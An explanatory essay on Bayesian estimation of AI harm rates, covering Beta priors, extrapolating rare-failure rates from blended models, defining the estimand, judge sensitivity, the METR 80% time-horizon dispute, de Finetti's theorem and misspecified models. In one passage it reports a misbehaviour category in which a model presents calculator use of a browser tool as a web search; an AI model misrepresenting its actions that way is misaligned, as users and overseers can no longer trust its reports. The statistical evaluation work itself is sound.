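# Priors on Observable Quantities versus Model Parameters in Bayesian AI Risk Estimation

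## What does a Bayesian estimate of a harm rate consist of?

A safety evaluation is a test that developers or outside auditors run on an AI model to find out what harmful things it does and how often. To test a large language model, the evaluator gives it a set of inputs (prompts) and has a person or a second model judge each output harmful or harmless. The result is often a rate. For example, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) reports that 98.76% (±0.29 points) of Claude Opus 4.1's responses to clearly rule-breaking requests were harmless, a harm rate of about 1.24%. This rate is for English requests, with a single reply to each and one way of judging, and it can change if the set-up does. Anthropic found in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where standing safety instructions precede the conversation, than through the programming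 interface without them.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes two jobs for evaluations. The first is to stress the model in situations that ordinary users would seldom create, and the second is to estimate which kinds of misbehaviour to expect in real use and how often. The second job is forecasting, and anyone with the later data can check the forecast. The OpenAI team replayed old ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 writing the next reply, and predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the live figures. They predicted that one kind (using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search) would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 turns, but the rate in production was 35.2 per 100,000.

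Rare harms are even harder to estimate, because tests are much smaller than deployments. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with deployed models that may handle billions of queries a day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that, at a harm rate of one in a million, a million queries a day produce one harmful output a day on average. They also put 313 harmful requests to the open model Llama-3.1-8B. 1.6% of the requests got a harmful reply when they took one answer built from the model's most probable words, but 74.0% got at least one when they randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request.

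An evaluator often has to estimate a harm rate from few harmful outputs, or none. Bayesian statistics is one way to do this. The evaluator assigns a probability distribution to the possible values of an unknown quantity, based on how plausible each value is, and then updates the distribution with the data using Bayes' rule. Someone has to choose which unknown quantity the starting distribution describes. In the simplest evaluations, there is only one candidate.

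### One rate, sampled directly

Suppose the evaluator draws prompts at random from a fixed population and collects one model output per prompt. Each output then has the same chance p of being harmful, regardless of whether the other outputs are harmful.

That supposition is already a statistical model, which is a set of assumptions, expressed as probabilities, about how the data came about. A model is *parametric* if a fixed, finite list of numbers, called its parameters, is enough to identify one particular set of probabilities among all those the model allows. Here the only parameter is p. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, argues that evaluators should adopt such a model openly and disclose its assumptions, since averaging over test questions also relies on assumptions but leaves them unstated.

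The *likelihood* is the probability that the model gives to the data actually seen, as a function of the parameter. For r harmful outputs among n it has the binomial form:

C(n, r) × p^r × (1 − p)^(n − r)

where C(n, r) counts the ways of choosing which r of the n outputs are the harmful ones. Take an invented test with 20 outputs, one of them harmful. The likelihood is 20 × p × (1 − p)^19, which comes to 0.165 if p is 1%, 0.377 if p is 5% and 0.007 if p is 30%. A rate of 5% therefore fits the data best, 1% fits tolerably and 30% fits badly. How believable each rate is remains open, because that also depends on what the evaluator knew beforehand.

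The *prior* expresses that earlier knowledge as a probability distribution for the unknown before the data come in. The *posterior* is the distribution afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior by the likelihood at every value of p, then rescaling the result so that the total probability is 1.

The Beta distribution is a convenient prior for a rate. Beta(u, v) has a density proportional to p^(u − 1) × (1 − p)^(v − 1) and a mean of u/(u + v). Multiplying it by the binomial likelihood adds the exponents, so after r harmful outputs in n trials the posterior is another Beta distribution, Beta(u + r, v + n − r). Each harmful output adds one to the first parameter and each harmless output adds one to the second, so u and v work like counts from an earlier, imaginary test. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026)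 uses this update for properties such as whether a model refuses a harmful prompt.

Under the uniform prior Beta(1, 1), every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. After one harmful output in 20, the posterior is Beta(2, 20). Its mean is 2/22, or 9.1%, and its middle 95% runs from 1.2% to 23.8%. This range is a 95% credible interval, meaning that, given the model and the prior, p lies inside it with probability 95%.

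The usual textbook error bar does worse on the same data. It gives 5% plus or minus 9.6 points, so its lower end is −4.6%, an impossible rate. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true rates. They found that with 100 outputs, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the Beta posterior did well, but so did the Wilson interval, a non-Bayesian formula from 1927, so this easy case is only weak evidence for using Bayesian methods.

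The prior adds information from outside the test. Suppose the evaluator has reason to expect a rate near 1% and chooses Beta(1, 99), which carries the same weight as 100 imaginary outputs, one of them harmful. The same 20 real outputs now lead to Beta(2, 118), with a mean of 1.7% and a credible interval from 0.2% to 4.6%. The mean is less than a fifth of what it was under the uniform prior. With 2,000 real outputs, 100 of them harmful, the mean would be 5.0% under the uniform prior and 4.8% under Beta(1, 99), so the choice between them would make little difference.

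People can use a prior without setting out to be Bayesian. Williams and colleagues replaced each raw rate K/N with (K + ½)/(N + 1) before comparing rates, so that the ratios between them stayed finite when a count was zero. That formula is the posterior mean under a Beta(½, ½) prior. For one harmful output in 20, it gives 7.1%.

All these figures are based on the assumption that outputs are independent, which is often false. Bowyer and colleagues warn about benchmarks with clustered questions, such as several questions on one passage of text. Five outputs from each of four prompts usually provide less information about the population of prompts than one output from each of 20. Kher and colleagues avoid part of the problem by giving every prompt its own rate and Beta prior, and they describe independence between prompts as a practical starting point.

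The parameter p is the harm rate itself, and it is the only quantity that needs a prior. Kher and colleagues note that observing an infinite number of outputs would remove all uncertainty about their own version of p. Choosing between Beta(1, 1) and Beta(1, 99) therefore means judging how often the model does harm, and evidence on earlier models or similar products bears directly on that judgment.

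### What a prior predicts

A prior on a parameter is also a forecast of data. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) describes a Bayesian model as a joint distribution over parameters and observables, so it can be examined from either end. From the data end, before any data have arrived, one sees the *prior predictive distribution*: the probability that the model and the prior together give to each possible data set. With d for the data and θ for the parameters,

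p(d) = ∫ p(d | θ) p(θ) dθ

The integral averages the probability of the data at each parameter value over the prior. It doesn't have to be solved by hand. *Bayesian Computation in Astronomy* (2023) describes a procedure that draws a parameter value from the prior, draws a data set from the model at that value, and repeats.

In the invented test of 20 outputs, the uniform prior gives every count of harmful outputs from 0 to 20 the same probability, 1/21. Although this prior sounded modest, it implies a 52% chance that at least half of the outputs are harmful. Few people testing a safety-trained model would bet at those odds. Under Beta(1, 99), there is an 83% chance that no output is harmful, and the chance of ten or more harmful outputs is below two in a billion. Someone who struggles to choose between two Beta curves may find it easy to choose between these forecasts.

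*Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (2017) recommends judging priors this way because the forecast reflects the prior and the likelihood together. It also warns that one cannot understand a prior on several parameters by examining the effect of one parameter while holding the others fixed. This warning applies to a model with two parameters, but not to one with only a single rate p.

### A rate too low to sample

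A harm may be so rare in the deployed model that sampling the model directly turns up no cases. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) point out in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that, for a given relative precision, the number of outputs someone has to label is inversely proportional to the rate. A rate of one in a million takes roughly ten thousand times as many labels as a rate of one in a hundred.

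An evaluator can work around this problem if they also have a less safety-trained variant of the same model, in which the harm is common. In a hypothetical evaluation based on the method in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026), the evaluator blends the two models by mixing the scores that each gives to every possible next word. A parameter, alpha, sets the mixture, from the less safety-trained variant at alpha = 0 to the deployed model at alpha = 1. The evaluator can sample and judge outputs from the blends in between, even though these are never deployed to users.

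Harm becomes rarer as the dial moves towards 1. The evaluator measures the harm rate at several settings where harm still shows up, plots the base-10 logarithm of each rate against alpha, and fits a straight line:

log10(rate) = a + b × alpha

On this scale, −1 means a harm rate of one output in ten, and −2 means one in a hundred. The line has height a at alpha = 0 and slope b. A slope of −1 would mean that the harm rate falls tenfold as alpha goes from 0 to 1. At alpha = 1 the height is a + b, so the estimated harm rate of the deployed model is 10^(a + b).

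A Bayesian version of this calculation goes as follows.

1. At each setting of the dial, treat the count of harmful outputs as binomial, with the rate that the line gives there, 10^(a + b × alpha).
2. Multiply the binomial terms for all the settings together. The product is the likelihood, now a function of the pair (a, b).
3. Put a prior on a and b jointly.
4. Multiply prior and likelihood. The tidy Beta formula no longer applies, so a computer draws many pairs (a, b) from the posterior.
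5. Work out 10^(a + b) for every pair. The spread of the results is the posterior for the deployed model's harm rate.

The calculation uses no output from the deployed model. Its results for alpha = 1 come entirely from counts taken at other values of alpha, the straight-line assumption, and the prior.

The harm rate at alpha = 1 is the frequency at which the deployed model produces harmful outputs, given fixed inputs, sampling settings and judge. That frequency exists whether or not anyone fits a line, and a large enough sample would reveal it. The numbers a and b, by contrast, describe a line that someone chose to fit because points from earlier experiments fell near one. Pernice and Aranguri call the relation empirical and say that it may break in other settings. Reichherzer and colleagues likewise note that the mathematics of blending does not in general make the logarithm of the failure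 rate a straight line.

Even if the line fits well, a and b depend on how the evaluator labels the dial. If the dial runs from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, b shrinks to a tenth of its value, even though no model has changed. Reichherzer and colleagues put the ordinary model at 0 and its safety-tuned version at −1, and they caution that one unit represents a different shift for each safety-tuned model. A slope learned on one model is therefore a doubtful guide to the slope on another.

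The intercept a is not always the logarithm of a model's harm rate, even though alpha = 0 corresponds to a real model with a real harm rate. The straight line stops fitting when harm is very common, so Pernice and Aranguri fit it only to settings where the rate is below 50%. When extended back to alpha = 0, such a line can rise above zero on the logarithmic scale, which would correspond to a harm rate above 100%.

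An evaluator will often have some opinion about the deployed model's harm rate before the test begins. The record of its predecessor is one reasonable source. When Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it, the simulation did better in only 11 of 20 categories. An evaluator is less likely to have an opinion about the slope of a line through blended models. Yet step 3 requires a prior on a and b, the two numbers that describe the line, and the deployed rate appears only in step 5. Should the prior go on a and b or on the harm rate they are used to estimate, and does the choice change the answer?

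## What exactly is the quantity to be estimated?

Two evaluators can agree that a model's harm rate is 1% when one means the rate on a benchmark's prompts and the other means the rate on everything users will send next month. Before choosing a prior, they need to agree on the *target quantity*, or estimand, which is the real-world number the evaluation should estimate, defined without reference to any statistical model. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (Sosa and Betancourt, 2026) treats the choice of target as part of the statistical method. Neither the data nor the algorithm determines the target, and the same records can be used to estimate different targets for different questions.

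### Writing the target out in full

Take the claim "the model is rarely harmful". Nobody can check it as it stands. An evaluator could replace it with a definition like this one, in which every detail is invented:

| Part of the definition | Choice |
|---|---|
| Model version | Model M, release 2.1, with the standing instructions that it has on the public website |
| Population of inputs | All English messages that users send to the website in November 2026, each with the conversation before it |
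| Sampling setting | One reply per message, at the website's usual randomness setting |
| Definition of harm | The reply contains specific instructions that would help someone injure another person |
| Judge | The majority verdict of three trained reviewers with a written guide. In testing, an AI judge stands in for them. It flags 90% of the replies they would call harmful and 1% of the replies they would call harmless |
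| Period | 30 days, or about 10 million replies |

The target quantity is the share of those 10 million replies that the reviewers would call harmful. "Rarely" can then be given a number, such as fewer than one in 100,000, or fewer than 100 harmful replies in the month. The definition includes no line, slope or prior, so people who disagree about statistics can still agree on what they are estimating.

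For trials with human participants, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that each study state which population, task, organisational context and AI implementation its findings apply to.

The definition should specify the judge, which is easy to leave out. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected replies from six models to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged all the replies under 12 differently worded sets of instructions, which shared one definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording. Even when Zhang kept the structure and framing of the instructions fixed and only rephrased them, the rate moved by up to 20.1 points. GPT-4.1's rate moved by just 2.1 points, so the wording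 matters much more for some models than for others. Zhang had no human verdicts to compare with and therefore calls such benchmarks under-specified, not inaccurate.

An evaluator could make the AI judge part of the definition, so that the target is the share of replies that this judge flags under these exact instructions. The judge then can't be wrong, but few people outside the evaluation will care about that number. In the invented definition above, the reviewers' verdict is what counts and the AI judge is a measuring instrument with known errors. If p is the true harm rate, s the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake, then

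flagged rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

With s = 90%, f = 1% and a true rate of one in 100,000, the judge flags about 1.0009% of replies, and more than 99.9% of those flags are false alarms. An evaluator who reported the flagged rate as the harm rate would overstate the harm rate by a factor of about a thousand.

The problem is worse if nobody knows s and f. Suppose a very large hypothetical test gives a flagged rate of 1.5%. The true rate would be 1.5% if the judge were perfect, 0.56% if the judge had s = 90% and f = 1%, and zero if the judge had f = 1.5%. Collecting more flags doesn't help the evaluator choose between these. Sosa and Betancourt, who use disease prevalence and an imperfect diagnostic test as their example, prove that if two states of the world produce the same distribution of data but different values of the target, no amount of such data is enough to determine which value is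 right. The evaluator needs other information, such as a sample of flagged and unflagged replies that the reviewers have checked themselves.

### Average, worst input, share above a threshold, at least one

Inputs differ in how dangerous they are. Write p(x) for the chance that a fresh reply to input x is harmful. Someone who asks "how often is this model harmful?" could want any of four numbers:

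- The *average rate* is the mean of p(x) over the population of inputs. Multiplied by the number of queries, it gives the expected number of harmful replies.
- The *rate on the worst input* is the largest p(x). It matters if attackers can look for that input and reuse it. Anthropic uses the largest value among n sampled queries, so n has to be in the definition, because a larger sample will tend to contain a worse query.
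- The *share of inputs above a threshold* is the fraction of inputs for which p(x) exceeds some level, such as 50%. It counts the inputs that produce harm routinely and ignores those that do so once in a blue moon.
- The *chance of at least one harm in N queries* matters most when a single case would be unacceptable.

A model can look safe on three of these quantities and very unsafe on the fourth. If every input has a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the average rate and the worst input's rate are both 0.001%, and no input exceeds a 1% threshold. Over a million queries, however, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 99.995%.

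To calculate that chance when the rate is uncertain, start with a single rate p that applies to all N queries, and suppose that the queries are independent given p. One query passes without harm with probability 1 − p, and all N do so with probability (1 − p)^N. The evaluator doesn't know p but has a probability distribution for it, so the chance of no harm is the average of (1 − p)^N over that distribution. Writing E for this average,

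P(at least one harm in N queries) = 1 − E[(1 − p)^N]

It would be simpler to insert the mean of p into 1 − (1 − p)^N, but this can give a very wrong answer. Here are three invented beliefs about p, all with a mean of one in 10,000, for a deployment of 10,000 queries:

| Belief about p | Expected number of harms | Chance of at least one harm |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.01% | 1 | 63% |
| Beta(1, 9999) | 1 | 50% |
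| 99% probability that p is zero, 1% probability that p is 1% | 1 | 1% |

Only the top row matches the simple calculation. In the bottom row, if the bad case is true, at least one harm is almost certain and about a hundred are expected. The extra harms raise the expected number but can't raise the chance of at least one above certainty. Inserting the mean therefore never understates the chance of at least one harm, and often greatly overstates it. It also hides that if any harm occurs, many may occur.

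The formula treats p as one unknown rate that all queries share. Uncertainty about that rate has a different effect from variation between inputs. If each query uses a new input drawn independently from the population, and the average rate over inputs is a known m, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − (1 − m)^N, however much the rates vary between inputs. This variation matters when someone sends the same input repeatedly. Suppose that one input in a thousand always produces harm and the rest never do. A user who picks an input at random and sends it a thousand times has a 0.1% chance of seeing any harm. If every input instead carried a 0.1% risk each time it was sent, the average rate would be the same, but the user's chance would be 63%.

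Real test results show such differences. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of its evaluation guidance, describes a group of language models that averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of questions. One set consists of word problems about simple tables, and the other asks whether logical statements are valid. The models' results on the table questions varied less between attempts at the same question but more from one question to another. A user who retried after a wrong answer would therefore gain less, on average, on a table question than on a logic question, even though the average scores on the two sets are about the same.

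### What evaluators usually choose

In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on the proportion of outputs that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity. The reviewers would rather call these proportions empirical rates or observed frequencies than probabilities, because the proportion of failures on a chosen set of prompts is not the probability that a deployed system will do harm. When they combined benchmark failure rates with estimates of how common each kind of request is in real use, the implied deployment risk could differ tenfold between systems with similar scores.

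NIST's February 2026 guidance, AI 800-3, addresses a narrower ambiguity. It distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark. The same distinction applies to harm rates.

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator runs each of 200 prompts a thousand times and finds that ten always produce harm and 190 never do. The harm rate on the benchmark is 5%, with almost no uncertainty. For the wider population of similar prompts, however, the evaluator has only 200 independent observations, ten of them harmful. Under a uniform prior, the posterior for the share of harmful prompts in that population is Beta(11, 191), with a 95% credible interval from 2.8% to 9.0%. Running the same prompts more times won't narrow that interval.

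NIST found the same pattern when it tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. The uncertainty ranges were wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models differed clearly on the benchmark but not on the wider population of questions. NIST leaves the choice between the two accuracies to the evaluator, though it notes that evaluators often want to make the broader claim. An evaluator who does so still has to describe which questions count as "similar questions". If the benchmark's designers picked their prompts for difficulty, the wider population consists of equally difficult prompts, which ordinary users may rarely send.

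### The dispute over METR's 80% horizon

In early 2026, an argument about a well-known AI measurement depended on how the quantity being measured was defined. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures the length of software task that an AI has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. It calls this the AI's 50% time horizon. It also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter because the AI has to succeed more reliably.

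METR gets both the 50% and 80% horizons by fitting one S-shaped curve per AI to its success plotted against the logarithm of task length. The curve's two parameters are h, the 50% horizon, and β, the steepness. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and a sixteenth if β is 0.5. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, METR's Thomas Kwa described the 80% figure as something of an afterthought and warned that it is not fully independent of the 50% figure.

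A month later, Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed the data with a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Jonas Moss estimated that they differ enormously. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for an AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. This leaves two ways to define an 80% horizon:

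- The *typical* horizon is the length at which the AI has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for that length.
- The *marginal* horizon is the length at which the AI has an 80% chance on a task picked at random from all tasks of that length.

The task length at which an AI has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty can differ from the length at which it has an 80% chance on a random task. In an invented example, an AI has an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, on tasks of average difficulty at a certain length. These make up a third of the tasks. Another third are easy, with odds 20 times better, so the chance is 98.8%. The remaining third are hard, with odds 20 times worse, so the chance is 16.7%. The average over all three groups is only 65%, because the chance can't rise far above 80% on the easy tasks but can fall far below it on the hard ones. The tasks have to be shorter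 for the AI to have an 80% chance on a random one. For a 50% chance, the two lengths are the same, because the chances for the three groups become 95.2%, 50% and 4.8%, which average 50%.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated a typical 80% horizon of about 21 minutes and a marginal one of about 0.8 minutes, while METR had reported about 15 minutes. Moss argued that the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, and that METR's published 80% horizons were too long by about a factor of ten because METR had computed roughly the typical horizon instead.

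One reply from METR's side in the comments, apparently by Kwa, pointed out that METR fits its curve to all attempts on all tasks of a given length, including the unusually hard ones. Its method is therefore closer to the marginal definition. METR could not compute a typical horizon because it never calculates an average difficulty for each length. For one of the newest models in the data, probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's typical horizon was around 110 minutes and the marginal horizon was 5 minutes, while METR's figure was 42 minutes.

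A statistician who works with METR, apparently Alexander Barry, agreed that the marginal horizon is the right target, but Barry's own Bayesian model had produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that the recorded task lengths explained the difference. METR had timed people on some tasks but had only an estimate of how long a person would take on others. Moss used a single spread for both kinds, so errors in the estimates would look like differences in difficulty and lower the marginal horizon. Barry had defined the horizon only for tasks with measured times. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times.

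Moss then withdrew the claim that METR's approach was about the typical task, though the post still includes it. Moss still defended the low marginal estimates as correct if the recorded human times are exact. Better estimates would require modelling the errors in those times, and with so little public data the results would depend heavily on the prior. Moss thought this was already true of 80% horizons.

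All three came to favour the marginal definition, but their estimates remained far apart. The gap is partly statistical and partly still due to differences in the target, because "a random task of this length" means something different if tasks with estimated lengths are excluded.

Later work supports the claim that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at how often an AI's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed. A simple model in which task length alone determines an AI's chance of success predicts that this would happen in about 60% of the sets of attempts, but it happened in 83%. They also give the definition that the earlier argument lacked. For a stated distribution of tasks, the q-horizon is the length at which the expected success rate among tasks of that length equals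 q. This marginal definition works for any statistical model of the curve.

The distribution of tasks remains the main weakness. Kwa concedes in the note that the population METR's tasks come from is not very well defined. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis, even though reasonable alternative curves could raise recent models' 80% horizons by as much as a factor of two. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical puzzles and treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark rather than fixed properties of an AI model.

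The same confusion can arise in a more extreme form with harm rates. If one prompt in a thousand always produces harm and the rest never do, the typical prompt is safe. An expert asked about "a typical prompt" will give a number close to zero, and it would be a mistake to use that number as a prior for the average rate.

### Can anyone observe a rate?

An *observable quantity* is one whose value we could in principle determine by observation. The share of harmful replies among November's 10 million is observable because the reviewers could read them all. The chance p that model M produces a harmful reply is not observable. We can think of p as the proportion of harmful replies in an endless series, but we can only ever see a finite number of replies, and the proportion among those only approximates p.

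The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who held that probabilities are degrees of belief, worked out in the 1930s why it can still make sense to have a prior on p. His argument starts from beliefs about outcomes. Suppose an evaluator is about to see a series of outputs, each harmful (1) or harmless (0), and considers any two sequences of the same length equally probable if they contain the same number of harmful outputs. For example, if exactly one of ten outputs is harmful, it is as likely to be the third as the seventh. Such beliefs are called *exchangeable*. They don't require the outputs to be independent, so the evaluator may well expect more harmful outputs after seeing a run of them.

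De Finetti's representation theorem covers series that could continue without end. If the evaluator's beliefs about such a series are exchangeable, there is exactly one probability distribution F on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every n and every particular sequence with r harmful outputs among n,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p^r × (1 − p)^(n − r) dF(p)

The evaluator's beliefs about outcomes are the same as if each output were harmful with probability p, independently of the others, where p is an unknown rate with prior F. F is also the evaluator's distribution for the *limiting frequency*, the value that the proportion of harmful outputs approaches as the series continues. Exchangeable beliefs about outputs are enough to imply this prior, so the evaluator does not have to assume that such a rate exists.

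Predictions about outputs also determine features of F. Under the formula, the probability that the next output is harmful equals the mean of p, and the probability that the next two are both harmful equals the mean of p². Suppose an evaluator gives the next output a 1% chance of being harmful and would raise this to 2/101, or about 2%, after seeing one harmful output. The probability that both are harmful is then 1/100 × 2/101, or about one in 5,000. These two answers fit the Beta(1, 99) prior from the earlier test of 20 outputs. Other distributions fit them too, but adding the probabilities for all longer runs of harmful outputs would leave only one F.

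The theorem doesn't determine which F to use, and its conditions can fail. Order matters if the developer updates the model halfway through the month, or if a successful trick for getting harmful replies spreads among users on day ten. The formula can also fail for short series. Suppose an auditor knows that exactly one of two outputs is harmful but not which one. The two possible orders are equally likely, so the beliefs are exchangeable, but no F fits them. Two harmful outputs have probability zero, which would force p to be 0, and two harmless outputs also have probability zero, which would force p to be 1. *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (Persi Diaconis and David Freedman, 1980) shows that the formula is approximately right for a few outputs from a much longer exchangeable series.

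### A single deployment

Risk analysts disagree about whether to estimate the rate or the outcome. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick set out one position in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They define a frequency as the result of repeating something many times, even if only in a thought experiment, and a probability as a person's confidence given what they know. They conclude that a risk analysis should report a *probability of frequency*. For example, an evaluator might be 90% confident that the harm rate is below one in 100,000 and 99% confident that it is below one in 10,000.

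Terje Aven argues in *Foundations of Risk Analysis* (2003) that risk analysis should concern observable quantities. For an AI system, these could include the number of harmful replies next month or whether a serious incident occurs this year. In his view, probabilities express the analyst's uncertainty about those quantities, given some background knowledge, and there is no true underlying probability to estimate. Statistical models and their parameters are only tools for the calculation.

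For a deployment with millions of exchangeable replies, the choice makes little difference to the arithmetic. A distribution for p leads directly to a distribution for the number of harmful replies, and de Finetti's theorem connects the two in the other direction. If p is one in a thousand, the share of harmful replies among 10 million will almost certainly lie between 0.098% and 0.102%, so knowing the rate amounts to knowing the outcome. If p is one in 10 million, the expected number of harmful replies is one, but there is a 37% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more, so someone who has to plan for the month needs the distribution of the count.

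The disagreement matters more when the question is whether one particular release will lead to a catastrophe, because that release has only one outcome. Following Kaplan and Garrick, an evaluator would imagine many releases under similar conditions and put a probability distribution on the fraction that lead to catastrophe. But the evaluator has to decide which imaginary releases count as similar, and no observation can correct that decision. An evaluator following Aven would instead state a probability of catastrophe, together with the knowledge it is based on.

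Kaplan and Garrick's method preserves information that a single probability loses. Suppose one evaluator is sure that 10% of such releases would lead to a catastrophe. Another believes there is a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would always cause a catastrophe, and that none would happen without it. Both give this release a 10% chance of catastrophe, but only the second has a flaw to look for, and so a strong reason to postpone the release. A defender of Aven's view might answer that observation could settle whether the flaw exists, so the evaluator should state a probability for it directly and does not need imaginary releases. That answer is convincing when the evaluator can name the flaw. It is weaker when the evaluator only has a general sense of knowing too little, and in later work Aven asks analysts to report how strong their background knowledge is alongside the probability.

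An evaluator who extrapolates from blended models can treat the deployed model's harm rate as either a frequency or a count of future harmful replies, but neither approach applies to the slope of the fitted line.

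## When do a model's parameters have no true value?

An evaluator who puts a prior on the slope b might say there is a 60% chance that it lies between −7 and −5. This only makes sense if b has a true value.

A statistical model contains many candidate descriptions of how the data arise, one for each value of its parameters. If one candidate matches the real process exactly, its parameter value is the *true value*. In the earlier test of 20 outputs, the candidates were all the harm rates from 0 to 100%. If the outputs are independent and each has a 3% chance of being harmful, the true value of p is 3%. With a suitable prior, the posterior then concentrates on the true value as data accumulate.

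A model is *misspecified* if none of its candidates matches the process that generates the data. No parameter value is then true in this sense, but Bayes' rule works the same way and the posterior still narrows.

### What a misspecified model converges to

A hypothetical statistical model allows only two harm rates, 1% and 10%, but the real rate is 5%. An evaluator assigns each allowed rate a prior probability of 50%, collects 1,000 outputs and finds 50 harmful ones. These data are over 47 billion times more probable at 10% than at 1%. The evaluator therefore becomes almost certain that the rate is 10%, which is twice the real rate.

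Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, give the general rule. Under some technical conditions, the posterior concentrates on the *pseudo-true value*, which is the parameter value that brings the model closest to the real process. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p\*(y) is the real probability of an outcome y, and p(y | θ) is the model's probability for it, then

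D(θ) = Σ p\*(y) × log[ p\*(y) / p(y | θ) ]

and the pseudo-true value is the θ with the smallest D(θ). In words, take the ratio of the real probability to the model's probability for each outcome, take its logarithm, and average the results according to how often each outcome really happens. D is zero if the model is exactly right and positive otherwise. It is large when the model treats common events as nearly impossible.

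In the invented example, D is 0.0413 for the 1% rate and 0.0167 for the 10% rate, using natural logarithms. The difference is about 0.0246 per output, or 24.58 over 1,000 outputs, and e^24.58 is the factor of 47 billion.

Since p\*(y) doesn't depend on θ, minimising D is the same as maximising the average of log p(y | θ) over real outcomes. An evaluator can therefore approach the pseudo-true value without knowing p\*, by collecting data and fitting the model.

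The width of the posterior can also mislead. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (Frazier, Kohn and colleagues, 2023) explains that when the model is wrong, a 95% credible interval will not generally contain even the pseudo-true value 95% of the time. Statisticians can correct the width, but the corrected interval is still for the pseudo-true value, which may not be what the evaluator wanted to know.

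### A slope that depends on where the evaluator measures

Suppose that in the blended-model evaluation, the logarithm of the harm rate really follows a curve, not a straight line:

log10(rate) = −6 × alpha²

This curve is invented. At alpha = 1 it gives −6, so the deployed model's harm rate is one in a million. Suppose also that the evaluator collects enough outputs at each setting to make the measured rates practically exact. Their base-10 logarithms are then −0.54 at alpha = 0.3, −1.50 at 0.5, −2.94 at 0.7 and −4.86 at 0.9.

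One evaluator measures at alpha = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and fits a line by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared vertical errors. With three equally spaced settings, the slope is the difference between the outer two heights divided by the distance between their settings: (−2.94 + 0.54) / 0.4 = −6.0. The line passes through the average height, −1.66, at alpha = 0.5, so at alpha = 1 it reaches −1.66 − 6.0 × 0.5 = −4.66. A colleague measures at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and does the same calculation.

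| Settings measured | Fitted slope | Predicted log10 rate at alpha = 1 | Predicted harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | −6.0 | −4.66 | 22 in a million |
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | −8.4 | −5.62 | 2.4 in a million |

The real deployed rate is one in a million for both evaluators, so one estimate is 22 times too high and the other is 2.4 times too high. Both evaluators measured correctly, and more data at the same settings would only make each more certain of their own slope. The curve has no single true slope, because its steepness is different at every point, from 0 at alpha = 0 to −12 at alpha = 1. Each fitted slope is a pseudo-true value for one choice of settings.

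The slope also depends on how the evaluator fits the line. Least squares gives all three settings equal weight. The Bayesian calculation described earlier uses binomial counts, so with equal numbers of outputs per setting, it gives more weight to settings where harm is common, because the counts there estimate the logarithm of the rate far more precisely. As the number of outputs at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 grows, that calculation would converge on a slope of about −5.0 and a deployed rate of 86 in a million.

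An evaluator could easily overlook the curvature, because the least-squares line misses the measured heights by at most 0.16, a factor of 1.4 in the harm rate. With a more realistic 1,000 outputs at alpha = 0.7, only about one would be harmful, which is too few to detect an error of that size.

### Means and proportions

A wrong model can still give the right answer about a mean or a proportion. To see why, consider an *exponential family*, a class of models that includes the binomial, the Poisson (a standard model for counts) and the normal distribution with a known spread. For a single parameter, their probabilities have the form

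p(y | θ) = h(y) × exp(θ × T(y) − A(θ))

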